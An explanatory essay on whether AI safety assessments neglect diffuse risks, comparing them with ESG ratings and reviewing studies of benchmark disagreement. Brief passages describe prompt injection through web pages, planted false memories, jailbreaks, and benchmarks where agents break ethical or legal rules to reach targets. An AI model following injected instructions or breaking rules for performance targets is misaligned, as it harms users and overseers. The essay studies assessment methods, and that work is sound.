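# Do AI safety assessments neglect risks that leave no measurable local trace?

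## What do AI safety assessments examine, and which risks leave no local trace?

An AI safety assessment judges how much harm an AI model could do, or how well the company behind it controls that harm. Companies and governments rely at least partly on these assessments when they decide whether a model is fit for release. Most assessors examine something narrow and easy to inspect, such as a model's answers to a set of questions or a company's written policies. But nobody would discover some of the harms people worry about by reading one chatbot's replies. For example, people may slowly lose skills that they hand over to machines, or a few companies may end up with a great deal of power. Some researchers therefore suspect that assessors find the harms that are easy to detect and neglect the rest.

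### Four kinds of assessment

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare models. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, found that most of them test for predefined types of harm using predefined triggers. The tester might swap the names of demographic groups in a sentence and check for biased answers, or try a fixed list of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). A current example is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses.

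A system card, or model card, is the report a developer publishes with a model to describe tests of the model and their results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5.5 covers weapons, cyberattacks, the automation of AI research and the risk that the model acts against its developer's intentions. It also includes results on child safety, mental health and political even-handedness, so developers do not test only for catastrophes.

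Many of these tests are based on a safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains the two thresholds in the company's framework for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon. OpenAI's framework has its own tracked categories, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026)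 reports on biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

A scorecard is a published safety grade or ranking of models or companies. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute publishes one of the best known, the AI Safety Index, which grades AI companies.

Investors have used similar grades for much longer. ESG ratings score a company's environmental, social and governance performance, or the risks it faces in those areas. Firms such as MSCI and Sustainalytics sell them mainly to investors, who use them to pick shares and build "sustainable" funds. Like someone grading an AI company, an ESG rater has to reduce a broad subject to a grade, and much of the information is available only if the company chooses to disclose it. Researchers have had decades to study ESG ratings, so they can check how much raters disagree about the same company (usually called divergence)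 and what companies do once they know what earns a good score. AI scorecards are too new for that. Many ESG ratings, however, concern risks to the company's own profits, whereas an AI safety grade mostly concerns harm to everyone else.

### Three tests for a local trace

Bengio and colleagues point out that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are "diffuse, delayed, or difficult to trace", because those harms fall on other people. These properties also make harms harder to assess.

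A risk leaves a local trace if someone can see evidence of it by examining one model, one company or one interaction within the period of the assessment. The trace is clear when someone can attribute the harm to one model or company, and the harm appears before the assessment ends and in the unit that the assessors test. That unit may be an output, a conversation or an agent run (a stretch in which the model carries out a task with software tools, largely on its own). A risk that meets none of these conditions is diffuse, meaning that its harm is spread over so many people, systems or years that no single case shows it. Many risks meet some of the conditions but not others.

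| Harm | Attributable to one model or company? | Appears within the assessment? | Appears in the unit tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Help with a biological weapon | The help, yes; an attack, perhaps | The help, yes; an attack, no | The help, yes; an attack, no |
| Loss of human skills through reliance on AI | Only where people use a single tool | Usually no; it takes months or years | No |
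| Concentration of power | In part | No; it takes years | No |
| Growing uniformity of information | No | No | No single output shows it |

The harmful answer needs little comment. There is a transcript with the model's name on it, and anyone can read it.

There is evidence that using AI can erode people's skills, but a normal safety test would miss this harm. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI help had dropped by about 6% three months after AI support was introduced. Assessors can have much less time than that. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an independent check of OpenAI's model for biological misuse, in which the testers received access on 26 October and delivered their final report on 13 November, 18 days later. But even a year of testing the model would not have revealed a loss of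 skill like the doctors', since the model's advice may have been excellent throughout. The loss shows up only when the doctor works without the AI, so it does not appear in the AI's transcripts.

One clinical study is weak support for a general claim about human skills. The other evidence that Bengio and colleagues cite, a survey of 666 people, is weaker still. Heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a questionnaire about their own critical thinking, which could mean that AI use weakens critical thinking or that people who dislike hard thinking use more AI. The tumour study does show that a harm with no local trace can still be measured, since the researchers measured the loss by testing the people instead of the machine.

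An assessor can partly assess concentration of power by looking at one company's revenue and market share. Whether these add up to a dangerous amount of power depends on rivals, customers and governments, and on what happens over years. A transcript of a model helping a civil servant draft a memo would look the same whether one company supplied every ministry in the world or fifty companies shared the work. The transcript also wouldn't show whether people were losing their influence over society to AI systems bit by bit, a risk known as gradual disempowerment.

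Uniformity of information leaves the least local trace. An accurate, well-sourced answer from a model becomes a problem only when several million people receive the same one. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which people wrote with a chatbot's help, and both their text and their own opinions moved towards the views the model suggested. Opinions should become more alike if that effect holds outside the experiment and if most people use one of a few similar models, but both conditions are uncertain. An assessor could start by sampling one model a thousand times and measuring how much its answers vary, but the variety that matters is across a whole society, whose information comes from many models and many people.

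### Extreme risks and diffuse risks

A biological attack would be catastrophic, but the model's contribution to it would take place in conversations, and assessors can test for that contribution today. The biological weapon therefore differs from the last three cases, which are large, speculative dangers that nobody can observe.

To assess a harm that has not happened or that nobody can observe, evaluators use a proxy test, which measures something observable now in its place. Treaties and national security laws restrict research on actual weapons, so researchers often measure how much a model helps with harmless procedures that resemble the dangerous ones, such as making a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria. Other researchers test what a model knows. On the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. The tested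 version had some of its safeguards switched off, and the score excludes questions the model refused to answer, so it reflects what the model knows, and an ordinary user would get less.

Anthropic used present-day test results like these to decide how to guard against a disaster that has never occurred. It judged, with what it called some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached the lower of the company's two weapons thresholds but not the higher one. It released the public version, Claude Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as the previous model.

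These proxies are repeatable, apply to a particular model, and give higher scores as models improve, but it is much less certain that a high score means a higher chance of an attack. Uplift studies compare people who have access to a model with people who have only the internet. Bengio and colleagues report that earlier studies found little or no effect, generally too small to be statistically significant, while a more recent one found that models without safeguards gave substantial help on stand-in tasks for acquiring a weapon. The earlier studies had small samples and tested models that soon became outdated. Nobody can check the proxies or the uplift results against a record of real AI-assisted attacks.

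The severity of a harm is separate from how widely it is spread. A rude reply is mild and local, a biological attack with a chatbot's help would be extreme but leave a local trace beforehand, and gradual disempowerment would be both extreme and diffuse. A diffuse harm can still have a good local proxy. Climate change is diffuse, but an ESG rater can count the tonnes of carbon dioxide a company emits, and physics links those emissions to warming. AI assessors have no such link for most diffuse risks. Bengio and colleagues write that researchers lack methods for detecting how individual losses of autonomy add up across society, and that the larger effects remain highly speculative.

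The term "systemic risk" can mislead because it has more than one meaning. It ordinarily means a risk to a whole society, market or institution, and Bengio and colleagues use it for risks that come from the widespread use of AI across society and the economy. The EU's AI Act applies it to general-purpose models that pose risks of large-scale harm. Under the Act, one model that could help a terrorist make a pathogen poses a systemic risk, even though an assessor can look for the danger in a single conversation.

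### The case that assessors miss hidden failures

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) state the worry most fully in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, published in July. They argue that discussion of AI safety focuses disproportionately on visible failures, among which they include obvious harms, dramatic misuse and hypothetical catastrophes. The failures they consider most neglected have four features. They are plausible, in that they look like ordinary work. They are distributed across models, tools, staff and institutions, with no single bad answer to point to. They build up over sessions and retraining cycles. They also degrade correction by weakening the people and procedures that would otherwise have caught the error.

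The first three features match the tests for a local trace fairly well. The fourth adds that a harm can weaken people's ability to detect it. If reliance on AI makes reviewers worse at spotting mistakes, a fall in reported errors could mean that they are missing more of them.

Kasneci and Kasneci sort these failures into five layers, each a kind of "integrity" that a system can lose. Epistemic integrity concerns whether a system presents evidence and doubt accurately enough for people to rely on it the right amount. They use the term "calibration debt" for the gap that opens when a tool is right so often that people stop checking it. Control integrity concerns whether permissions hold up under attack, such as prompt injection, where someone hides instructions to the model in a web page. Temporal integrity concerns safety over long conversations and across sessions, where a false "memory"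 planted once can affect the model's behavior weeks later. Organizational integrity is lost when, for example, a human reviewer approves every decision but has neither the time nor the authority to reject one. Ecosystem integrity concerns the information that everyone draws on. Models increasingly learn from and search through text that other models wrote, and rare facts and unusual views may become scarcer while answers stay as accurate as before. They note that this depends on how much new human writing remains available, and they treat the newer evidence as an early warning.

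Some of these layers are much more hidden than others. Prompt injection leaves a clear local trace, and Anthropic reports several evaluations of it for Claude Opus 5.5, along with tests over multi-turn conversations, so "not instrumenting" is too strong a description there. The phrase fits the organizational and ecosystem layers better, where the evidence is in a hospital's review logs or in the state of the web as a whole. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest measurements even for these layers, such as planting known errors to see how many reviewers catch, or tracking the diversity of sources a search system returns. They describe these as illustrations that have not been generally validated, and say that the field has no robust measures of source diversity or of an institution's ability to correct its errors.

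The paper presents itself as a perspective that organizes other people's findings, and it does not estimate how common any of these failures are. It does not claim that they are equally frequent or severe, and its diagrams of risk building up over time illustrate a hypothesis. The paper gives good reasons to expect a blind spot, but showing that one exists requires counting what assessors cover.

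Expert opinion leans the same way, though it is again not a count. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, calls the study of AI's effects on society "greatly under-emphasized in current research". It attributes this to the subject being forward-looking and systemic. It also warns that waiting for clear evidence before acting can lead to the systematic neglect of some risks.

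### Three meanings of neglect

"Neglect" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The simplest kind of neglect is not testing for a risk at all. Coverage is the share of relevant risks for which an assessment has at least one indicator or test, so a system card with nothing on users' skills has no coverage of skill loss. Checking coverage mostly means reading the assessment. A gap in one assessment may be a sensible division of labour, but it matters if no one else fills it. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had addressed. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities to complement broader efforts, such as a United Nations scientific panel.

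An assessment can also cover a risk but give it very little weight. Suppose a scorecard has thirty equally weighted indicators, one of which concerns concentration of power. A company that went from the worst possible score to the best on that indicator would raise its total by about 3% of the scale. Whether that is too little depends on how likely and how bad one thinks the risk is.

Crowding out occurs when rewarding scored work causes people to do less unscored work. Suppose a developer has three researchers studying how its users' skills change over several years, and a new scorecard starts to reward resistance to jailbreaks. The scorecard crowds out their study if the company moves them onto jailbreaks, but not if it hires three more people for that work and the study continues, however lopsided the scorecard is. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing how much effort went into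 the unscored work before and after the scorecard was introduced, and what would have happened to that work without it, which can't be learned from a list of missing indicators.

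## How much do ESG raters disagree, and do AI safety tests disagree in the same way?

A rating is more useful if another competent rater would give roughly the same one, but ESG raters often disagree. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six prominent ratings of the same 924 companies, using 2014 data from KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI. A correlation of 1 would mean that two raters' scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 would mean that neither rater's scores help to predict the other's. Across the 15 pairs of raters, the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. Raters agreed more on environmental matters (0.53 on average) than on social ones (0.42) or governance (0.30).

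With an average correlation of 0.54, one company can still get very different grades from different raters. Of the six raters, Sustainalytics agrees most closely with the others, yet some companies in its top 10% scored below average with other raters. Berg and colleagues also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which measures the reliability of all six raters together, and got 0.55. The usual advice is to avoid even tentative conclusions when alpha is below 0.667.

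Credit ratings, which grade how likely a borrower is to default, agree far more than ESG ratings do. Berg and colleagues put the correlation between credit raters at 0.99, after turning the letter grades in an older dataset into whole numbers. *Peer Groups Matter* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2026) cites a 2018 Wall Street Journal comparison in which one credit rating explained about 82% of the variation in another, against 13% for ESG ratings. These percentages are equivalent to correlations of about 0.91 and 0.36. The two comparisons used different data, so the exact figures matter less than the gap, which is large in both.

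Berg and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. Creditworthiness has a fairly clear definition, the probability of default, while people disagree about what counts as good ESG performance. Credit raters also work from financial reports whose standards have converged over a century, while companies have had wide discretion over what they say about ESG. AI safety looks more like ESG performance than creditworthiness on both counts.

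### Scope, measurement and weight

To find out why the raters disagreed, Berg and colleagues treated each rating as a weighted sum of scores in different categories:

R = w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + … + wₙCₙ

R is the company's rating, C₁ is its score in the first category (water, for instance) and w₁ is the weight the rater gives that category. Raters often use more complicated rules, such as different weights for different industries, but the simple sum still explained 79% of the variation in MSCI's ratings and at least 90% for each of the other five raters.

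The six raters used 709 indicators in total, from 38 at Moody's ESG to 282 at Refinitiv, and each rater organized them differently. To make the ratings comparable, Berg and colleagues sorted the indicators into 64 categories by what each was meant to measure, creating a category whenever at least two raters had an indicator for the same thing. They then averaged each rater's indicators within a category to get its score for that category. Only ten categories, including water, energy and product safety, had indicators from all six raters. More than 90 indicators had no counterpart at any other rater.

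With this common list, two ratings can differ in three ways. In scope divergence, one rater covers a category the other leaves out. In measurement divergence, both cover the category but score the company differently, perhaps because one judges labor practices by staff turnover and the other by the number of lawsuits. In weight divergence, they disagree about how much a category should count.

In an invented example that uses the paper's definitions, two raters grade one company. A score of 1.0 means one standard deviation above the average company.

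| Category | A's score | A's weight | B's score | B's weight | Common weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Labor practices | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Lobbying | 1.0 | 0.3 | Not covered | None | None |

Rater A's rating is 1.0 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.8. Rater B's is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.1. A rates the company well above average and B rates it slightly below average, so the difference to explain is 0.9.

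- **Scope:** Only A covers lobbying, which adds 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.3 to the difference.
- **Measurement:** For the shared categories, the calculation gives both raters the same weights, so that any difference must come from their scores. Berg and colleagues estimate these common weights from both raters' data, while the example simply takes the midpoint. The result is (1.0 − 0.5) × 0.3 + (0.5 + 0.5) × 0.3 = 0.45.
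- **Weight:** This is what remains, 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.45 = 0.15. The direct calculation gives the same answer: using A's own weights instead of the common ones raises A's rating by 0.05, and using B's own weights lowers B's by 0.10.

In this example, measurement accounts for half of the disagreement, scope for a third and weight for a sixth. When Berg and colleagues made the same calculation for all 924 companies and every pair of raters, measurement accounted on average for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. Agreeing on how much each category should count would therefore remove very little of the raters' disagreement.

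The sources of disagreement vary between pairs of raters. Between KLD and MSCI, scope contributed 81% and measurement only 17%, which makes sense because MSCI owns KLD and the two probably use similar data. Between Moody's ESG and Refinitiv, measurement contributed 79%. MSCI was the only rater for which scope contributed more than measurement on average, mainly because only MSCI scores how relevant each issue is to the particular company.

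The split between measurement and scope also depends on how broad the categories are. Two raters who score "supply chain" differently, for example, may have looked at different parts of the subject. If Berg and colleagues had matched only identical indicators, all of the divergence would have counted as scope, because the raters had none in common. When they used a standard list of 26 broader categories, the share for measurement rose to 60%. With a different statistical method, scope mattered as much as measurement. Weight played a minor role in these checks too, so that finding is more reliable than the exact ratio of 56 to 38 between measurement and scope.

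Broad categories can't explain all of the measurement disagreement, though. The correlation between raters on whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board was only 0.59, even though this is public record. On lobbying, scores from Sustainalytics and Moody's ESG were negatively correlated, so companies that did well with one tended to do badly with the other.

### The rater effect and the choice of peers

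Some of the measurement disagreement follows a pattern. A rater that gives a company a high score in one category tends to give it high scores in other categories too. Berg and colleagues call this the rater effect, also known as the halo effect.

The influence of a rater's overall view of a company was measured by comparing how much of the variation in category scores could be explained with and without it. The company's identity alone explained 22% of the variation, and adding the rater's overall view raised this to 38%. After allowing for a company being better in some categories than in others, the figures were 47% without the rater's overall view and 62% with it. The rater's overall view therefore added 16 percentage points in the first comparison and 15 in the second.

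Berg and colleagues do not establish the cause. One possibility is that raters assign analysts to companies instead of topics, so an analyst who thinks well of a company scores it higher on every topic. Another is that some raters give a bad score for any question a company leaves unanswered, so a company that ignores questionnaires would score badly on every topic, however well it performs.

The number of indicators can overstate how much a rater has examined. Because of the rater effect, many of the scores from a rater with sixty categories may repeat one general impression. At S&P Global, a tenth of the categories explained 75% of the variation in the overall rating. The effect also makes it riskier to average several raters, because their errors are not random and may not cancel out.

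ESG raters can disagree about a company because they compare it with different companies. Most grade a company against others in its industry, but they define industries differently, so the same conduct can look good in one group and mediocre in another. Kim and colleagues give the example of British American Tobacco, which Refinitiv puts in food and beverages, while MSCI and S&P Global put it in tobacco. Even those two tobacco groups differ, since in 2014 S&P Global's had nine companies and MSCI's had 36.

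Kim and colleagues studied 1,742 companies that four raters had graded between 2013 and 2019. The raters' industry averages typically differed by 0.23 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the differences between companies within an industry. Random mistakes about individual companies don't fully explain the gap between industry averages, because most of them would cancel out in an average. The gap was larger for environmental scores, at 0.34, even though environmental data are supposed to be the most objective.

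They then ran a simulation with carbon emissions data from Refinitiv and S&P Global. They rebuilt each rater's scores from its own data, then applied the same scoring method to both, and finally the same peer groups. Differences in peer groups accounted for about 30% of the industry-level disagreement. This figure covers only one part of the disagreement, for one kind of data and two raters, so it can't be added to the 56%, 38% and 6% as a fourth share.

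Changes to a widely used industry classification in 2014, 2016 and 2018 provide a check outside the simulation. Raters disagreed more about the average rating of the affected industries, but their disagreement about individual companies within them hardly changed. Industry-level disagreement was also greater for private companies, which usually disclose less.

### Agent-safety benchmarks

The AI studies below compare how different benchmarks rank the same models, which is a rough counterpart to the ESG correlations. None of them splits disagreement into scope, measurement and weight.

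*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve models on four benchmarks for agents. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks when a user asks it to. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether an agent resists prompt injection. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks ethical or legal rules to reach a performance target.

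Li and colleagues summarized the agreement between the four rankings with a statistic called Kendall's W. To calculate it, one ranks the models on each benchmark and adds up each model's ranks. One model had a missing result, which left eleven. If all four benchmarks put the eleven models in the same order, the safest model would have a total of 4 and the least safe a total of 44. If the rankings were unrelated, most of the totals would be closer to 24. W is the actual spread of the totals as a fraction of the widest possible spread:

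W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of benchmarks, n is the number of models, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total and the average total. W is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if every model has the same total. Tied ranks require a small correction.

Li and colleagues got a W of 0.10, with a p-value of 0.94, which means that unrelated rankings would show at least this much agreement 94% of the time. Four random rankings produce a W of 0.25 on average, so 0.10 is a little below the agreement expected by chance.

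The AgentDojo ranking seems to be the reason, as it partly reverses the others. Grok 4.20 scored worst on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but best on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 scored best on ODCV-Bench but tied for worst on AgentDojo.

There is good reason to be suspicious of the AgentDojo scores. According to them, every attack succeeded against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet on InjecAgent, which also tests prompt injection, no attack succeeded against any of the three. Li and colleagues suggest that very capable agents follow all instructions, including the attacker's. The two benchmarks use different attacks, so both results could be right. But the same pattern would appear if the AgentDojo scale were reversed, so that perfect security was recorded as total failure.

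Li and colleagues point out that the AgentDojo rankings were consistent across settings such as banking and travel, but an upside-down scale would be just as consistent. The paper does not contain enough information to tell whether the scale is upside down. Reversing the AgentDojo column in the published results raises W substantially, to about 0.5, which would be moderate agreement.

Ten of the eleven models scored zero on InjecAgent, so it adds almost nothing to the comparison. On AgentHarm, most models scored within a few percentage points of each other on a sample of 50 tasks, so chance could easily have changed their order. The 0.10 is therefore weak evidence that agent-safety benchmarks disagree.

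*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, July 2026) provides better evidence. It is a validity audit, which checks whether a score supports the use people make of it. Here the use was choosing a model for an agent, and the audit examined whether a developer could replace one safety benchmark with another. The main comparison covered 18 models on AgentHarm, InjecAgent and R-Judge. In R-Judge, the model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe.

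The three benchmarks ranked the models differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best safety score of the 18 models on AgentHarm, but on R-Judge it correctly cleared only 4% of the harmless records, the worst result of any model. Its AgentHarm score may not reflect much caution, because the score depends on how much of a harmful task the model completes. A weak model that tries and fails can look as safe as one that refuses.

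An early result from Wang and colleagues shows how misleading a small sample of models can be. When they had tested only seven, the models that were better at clearing harmless records on R-Judge tended to be less safe on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02 and the apparent trade-off disappeared. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. Even with all 18, leaving out a single developer's models could move the correlation to anywhere between −0.22 and +0.39.

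The ESG study by Berg and colleagues covered 924 companies, while an AI study may cover only one or two dozen models, several from the same developer. Adding a few models can greatly change a correlation based on eleven or eighteen.

The audit also found a flaw in R-Judge's scoring. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or about 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

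### Benchmarks for the same concept

The four benchmarks in Li and colleagues' study mostly test different risks, so their disagreement resembles scope divergence more than measurement divergence. Finding a counterpart to measurement divergence requires several tests meant to measure the same thing. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 for safety and 17 for capabilities such as reasoning. They grouped the benchmarks by concept and checked whether those in the same group ranked the models in a similar order. They dropped eight benchmarks because the models' scores were too close together or the rankings were unreliable, leaving 48 for analysis.

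Capability benchmarks in the same group tended to agree, but safety benchmarks often did not. Correlations were frequently close to zero or negative within the groups for refusal (whether a model turns down harmful requests), safety detection (whether it recognizes unsafe content) and bias. A developer could therefore report a good result on one refusal benchmark for a model that would have ranked near the bottom on another.

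Two benchmarks with the same format tended to rank models more alike than two benchmarks that tested the same concept. The formats were multiple-choice questions, free-text answers compared with a fixed correct answer, and free-text answers judged by a second language model. Similarly, a model's rank on one bias benchmark's questions about gender was closer to its rank on the same benchmark's questions about race than to its rank on another benchmark's questions about gender.

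As with the rater effect, scores for different subjects resemble each other because they come from the same source, but the mechanism is different. An ESG analyst may carry a good impression of a company from one category to the next, whereas a model may just be good at multiple-choice questions.

BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, may not measure bias at all. It asks questions such as which of two people is strong, when the text says only that a man and a woman often go to the gym together. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might pick the man, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that models' rankings on BBQ's accuracy score were closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. They also found that this score is often the only bias result companies report when they release a commercial model. A system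 card can therefore appear to cover bias when the score it reports mostly reflects reasoning.

Researchers suspected before these studies that safety tests measure something other than safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that many safety benchmarks rank models in much the same order as general capability tests do. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, hence the title. Desai and colleagues found that rankings on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were more closely related to capability than to each other. On privacy and unsafe behavior, more capable models tended to do worse.

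A safety benchmark's correlation with capability can depend on how the benchmark is scored. On R-Judge, Wang and colleagues found that F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared had a correlation of only 0.16. If two safety benchmarks both correlate strongly with capability, they will agree with each other even if neither measures safety well.

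### Should these tests agree at all?

Tests of different things can reasonably be expected to disagree. A model can refuse every criminal request and still be manipulated by a malicious web page, just as a company can have low emissions and a dishonest board. Wang and colleagues make this point, and say the disagreement they found does not invalidate any of the benchmarks. They also found that tests of similar behavior can agree. After they adjusted for general knowledge, scores on AgentHarm had a correlation of 0.72 with scores on a separate test of whether models give harmful answers to jailbreak prompts. Because this is based on 19 models, the true correlation could be quite a bit lower.

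I think the objection explains most of the disagreement in the two agent studies, but it doesn't justify a single safety score. If one developer ranks models for safety using only AgentHarm and another uses R-Judge, they may name different models as the safest even if both test correctly.

The objection is weaker against Desai and colleagues, whose benchmarks were supposed to measure the same concept. But a word like "bias" may cover several largely unrelated things, so Desai and colleagues do not treat a weak correlation as proof that a benchmark is badly made. Sometimes a negative correlation is even a good sign. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so researchers would expect scores on refusal and over-refusal tests to be negatively correlated if both tests work.

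Other cases are plain errors. Raters should not disagree about whether a chief executive also chairs the board, and a model that calls everything unsafe should not beat models that can tell safe from unsafe. Disagreement among ESG ratings and among AI safety tests therefore reflects a similar mixture of legitimate differences and bad measurement. Berg and colleagues estimated how much of the ESG disagreement came from differences in scope, but none of the AI studies described here includes a comparable estimate.

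### Disagreement is not neglect

Even a perfect estimate of how much assessors disagree would not show whether they neglect a risk. Suppose that rater A in the earlier example stopped covering lobbying, and that both raters then adopted the same scores and weights for water and labor practices. The difference between their ratings would fall from 0.9 to zero, and the ratings would look more reliable even though neither covered lobbying. Conversely, two prompt-injection benchmarks may both cover prompt injection and still contradict each other completely.

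The ESG data contain examples of shared neglect. Some raters collected information on clinical trials, environmental fines, genetically modified organisms and ozone-depleting gases, but Berg and colleagues estimated that these categories had zero weight in every rating that included them. Because no rating counted them, they added nothing to the disagreement between raters. A topic that none of the six raters measured would be even harder to notice, since Berg and colleagues built their list of categories from the raters' indicators.

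Scope divergence can reveal a missing category only if at least one rater covers it. Three of the six raters had an indicator for "systemic risk" and three did not, so comparing them shows the difference. If the first three had also left it out, the category would not have been on the list. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that none of the 40 agent-safety benchmarks they reviewed was mainly about robustness, which includes whether an agent behaves consistently when someone rewords a request. They found this by checking what each benchmark covers, and could not have found it from any value of W.

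Efforts to reduce disagreement could make neglect worse. Berg and colleagues write that raters can only reduce scope divergence by concentrating on the categories they have in common, and only ten of the 64 categories appeared in all six ratings. Raters who kept only those ten would agree more but cover fewer categories. If they instead all adopted every category that any of them uses, they would still miss risks that none of them measures.

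## Do ESG ratings favour what is easy to measure?

Critics suspect that companies earn good ESG ratings mainly by writing policies and publishing reports, which a rater can check without visiting the company, and that the pollution or injuries the companies cause count for much less. Two raters may agree about a company only because both have read its sustainability report.

Testing this requires sorting a rater's indicators by what they record. Policy indicators record what a company has committed to, disclosure indicators record what it publishes, and outcome indicators record what happened. Delmas and Blass (2010), in *Measuring Corporate Environmental Performance*, used all three. They checked whether the chief executive had signed the company's environmental policy (policy), whether an outside party had verified the numbers in its environmental report (disclosure), and how many pounds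 of toxic chemicals its American plants had released (outcome). The release figures came from the Toxic Release Inventory, a public database run by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and one of the few sources of comparable outcome data.

### Policies and pollution

Delmas and Blass ranked 15 chemical companies, mostly on data for 2005. An investor who chose companies by the quality of their reports would have picked DuPont and Dow first, but those two had the highest toxic releases per dollar of sales of the 14 companies with data. Clorox had the third-lowest releases and came 14th for reporting.

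Across the whole group the pattern was weaker. Reporting quality had a correlation of 0.62 with total pounds released, but large companies release more and can afford better reports. Dividing releases by sales lowered the correlation to 0.45, which could easily be chance with so few companies. Dow and DuPont also make plastics, and the plastics companies released about seven times as much per dollar of sales as the soap and toiletries companies. Reporting scores correlated more strongly, at 0.69, with the time a company's average plant spent in violation of environmental rules. Delmas and Blass suggest that companies caught breaking the rules have the most need to show improvement.

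Bams and van der Kroft (2026), in *Tilting the wrong firms?*, used a far larger sample and compared companies only with others in their industry. They built two scores from 169 indicators for 9,130 non-financial companies in 77 countries, covering 2003 to 2022. The "aspirations" score uses reporting, policies, protocols (such as safety training) and targets. The "performance" score uses controversies and outputs such as emissions and injuries.

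To avoid deciding how many tonnes of carbon dioxide are as bad as one injury, Bams and van der Kroft compared companies on each indicator separately instead of adding the indicators together. One company outranks another only if it does at least as well on every relevant indicator and better on at least one. If one has lower emissions and the other has fewer injuries, neither outranks the other. A company's score is the number of companies it outranks minus the number that outrank it. As a check, they compared the scores with EPA records. Companies with better performance scores had lower toxic releases and fewer fines. Companies with better aspirations scores ran more pollution-prevention projects but did not have lower toxic releases.

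They then compared both scores with four commercial ESG ratings. The table shows how many standard deviations each rating changes when a company's score is one standard deviation higher.

| Rater | Higher aspirations score | Higher performance score |
|---|---|---|
| MSCI | +0.39 | No clear change |
| FTSE | +0.55 | No clear change |
| S&P | +0.55 | −0.03 |
| Sustainalytics | +0.19 | −0.05 |

Random errors in the performance score would weaken its link to the ratings, so the table alone might exaggerate the contrast. A separate test using only carbon dioxide gave much the same result. Companies with emissions policies and targets had ratings 0.15 to 0.76 points higher on a ten-point scale. Actual emissions had no statistically significant effect at MSCI, FTSE or Sustainalytics. At S&P, a 1% cut in emissions was associated with a rise of 0.00021 points, so halving emissions would correspond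 to a rise of roughly 0.015 points.

These four ratings follow policies, targets and reports much more closely than outcomes. Bams and van der Kroft do not treat this as a fault. In their data, companies with higher aspirations tended to perform better in later years, though the improvement was slow, and they carried out green investment plans about three times as fast as plans to cut emissions. A company's promise can therefore be evidence of its future performance, and they consider how much it should count to be a normative question.

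### Predicting later pollution

*How Well do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, 2008), an earlier study of a different rater, is less favourable to promises. It examined KLD's environmental ratings of 588 large American companies between 1991 and 2003. KLD gave each company yes-or-no marks for seven strengths, such as a notably strong pollution-prevention program, and seven concerns, such as substantial emissions or recent fines. The study checked whether these marks predicted toxic releases, fines and major spills in data that came out later.

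Among companies of similar size in the same industry, one extra concern was associated with nearly three times the emissions and 69% higher penalties. Much of this was because heavy polluters tend to remain heavy polluters. After allowing for each company's past record, an extra concern was still associated with 33% higher emissions and 50% higher penalties.

The number of strengths predicted none of these outcomes. Companies with the pollution-prevention strength polluted slightly less, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Strengths may have predicted something the study did not measure, such as greener products. The pollution data also covered only plants in the United States.

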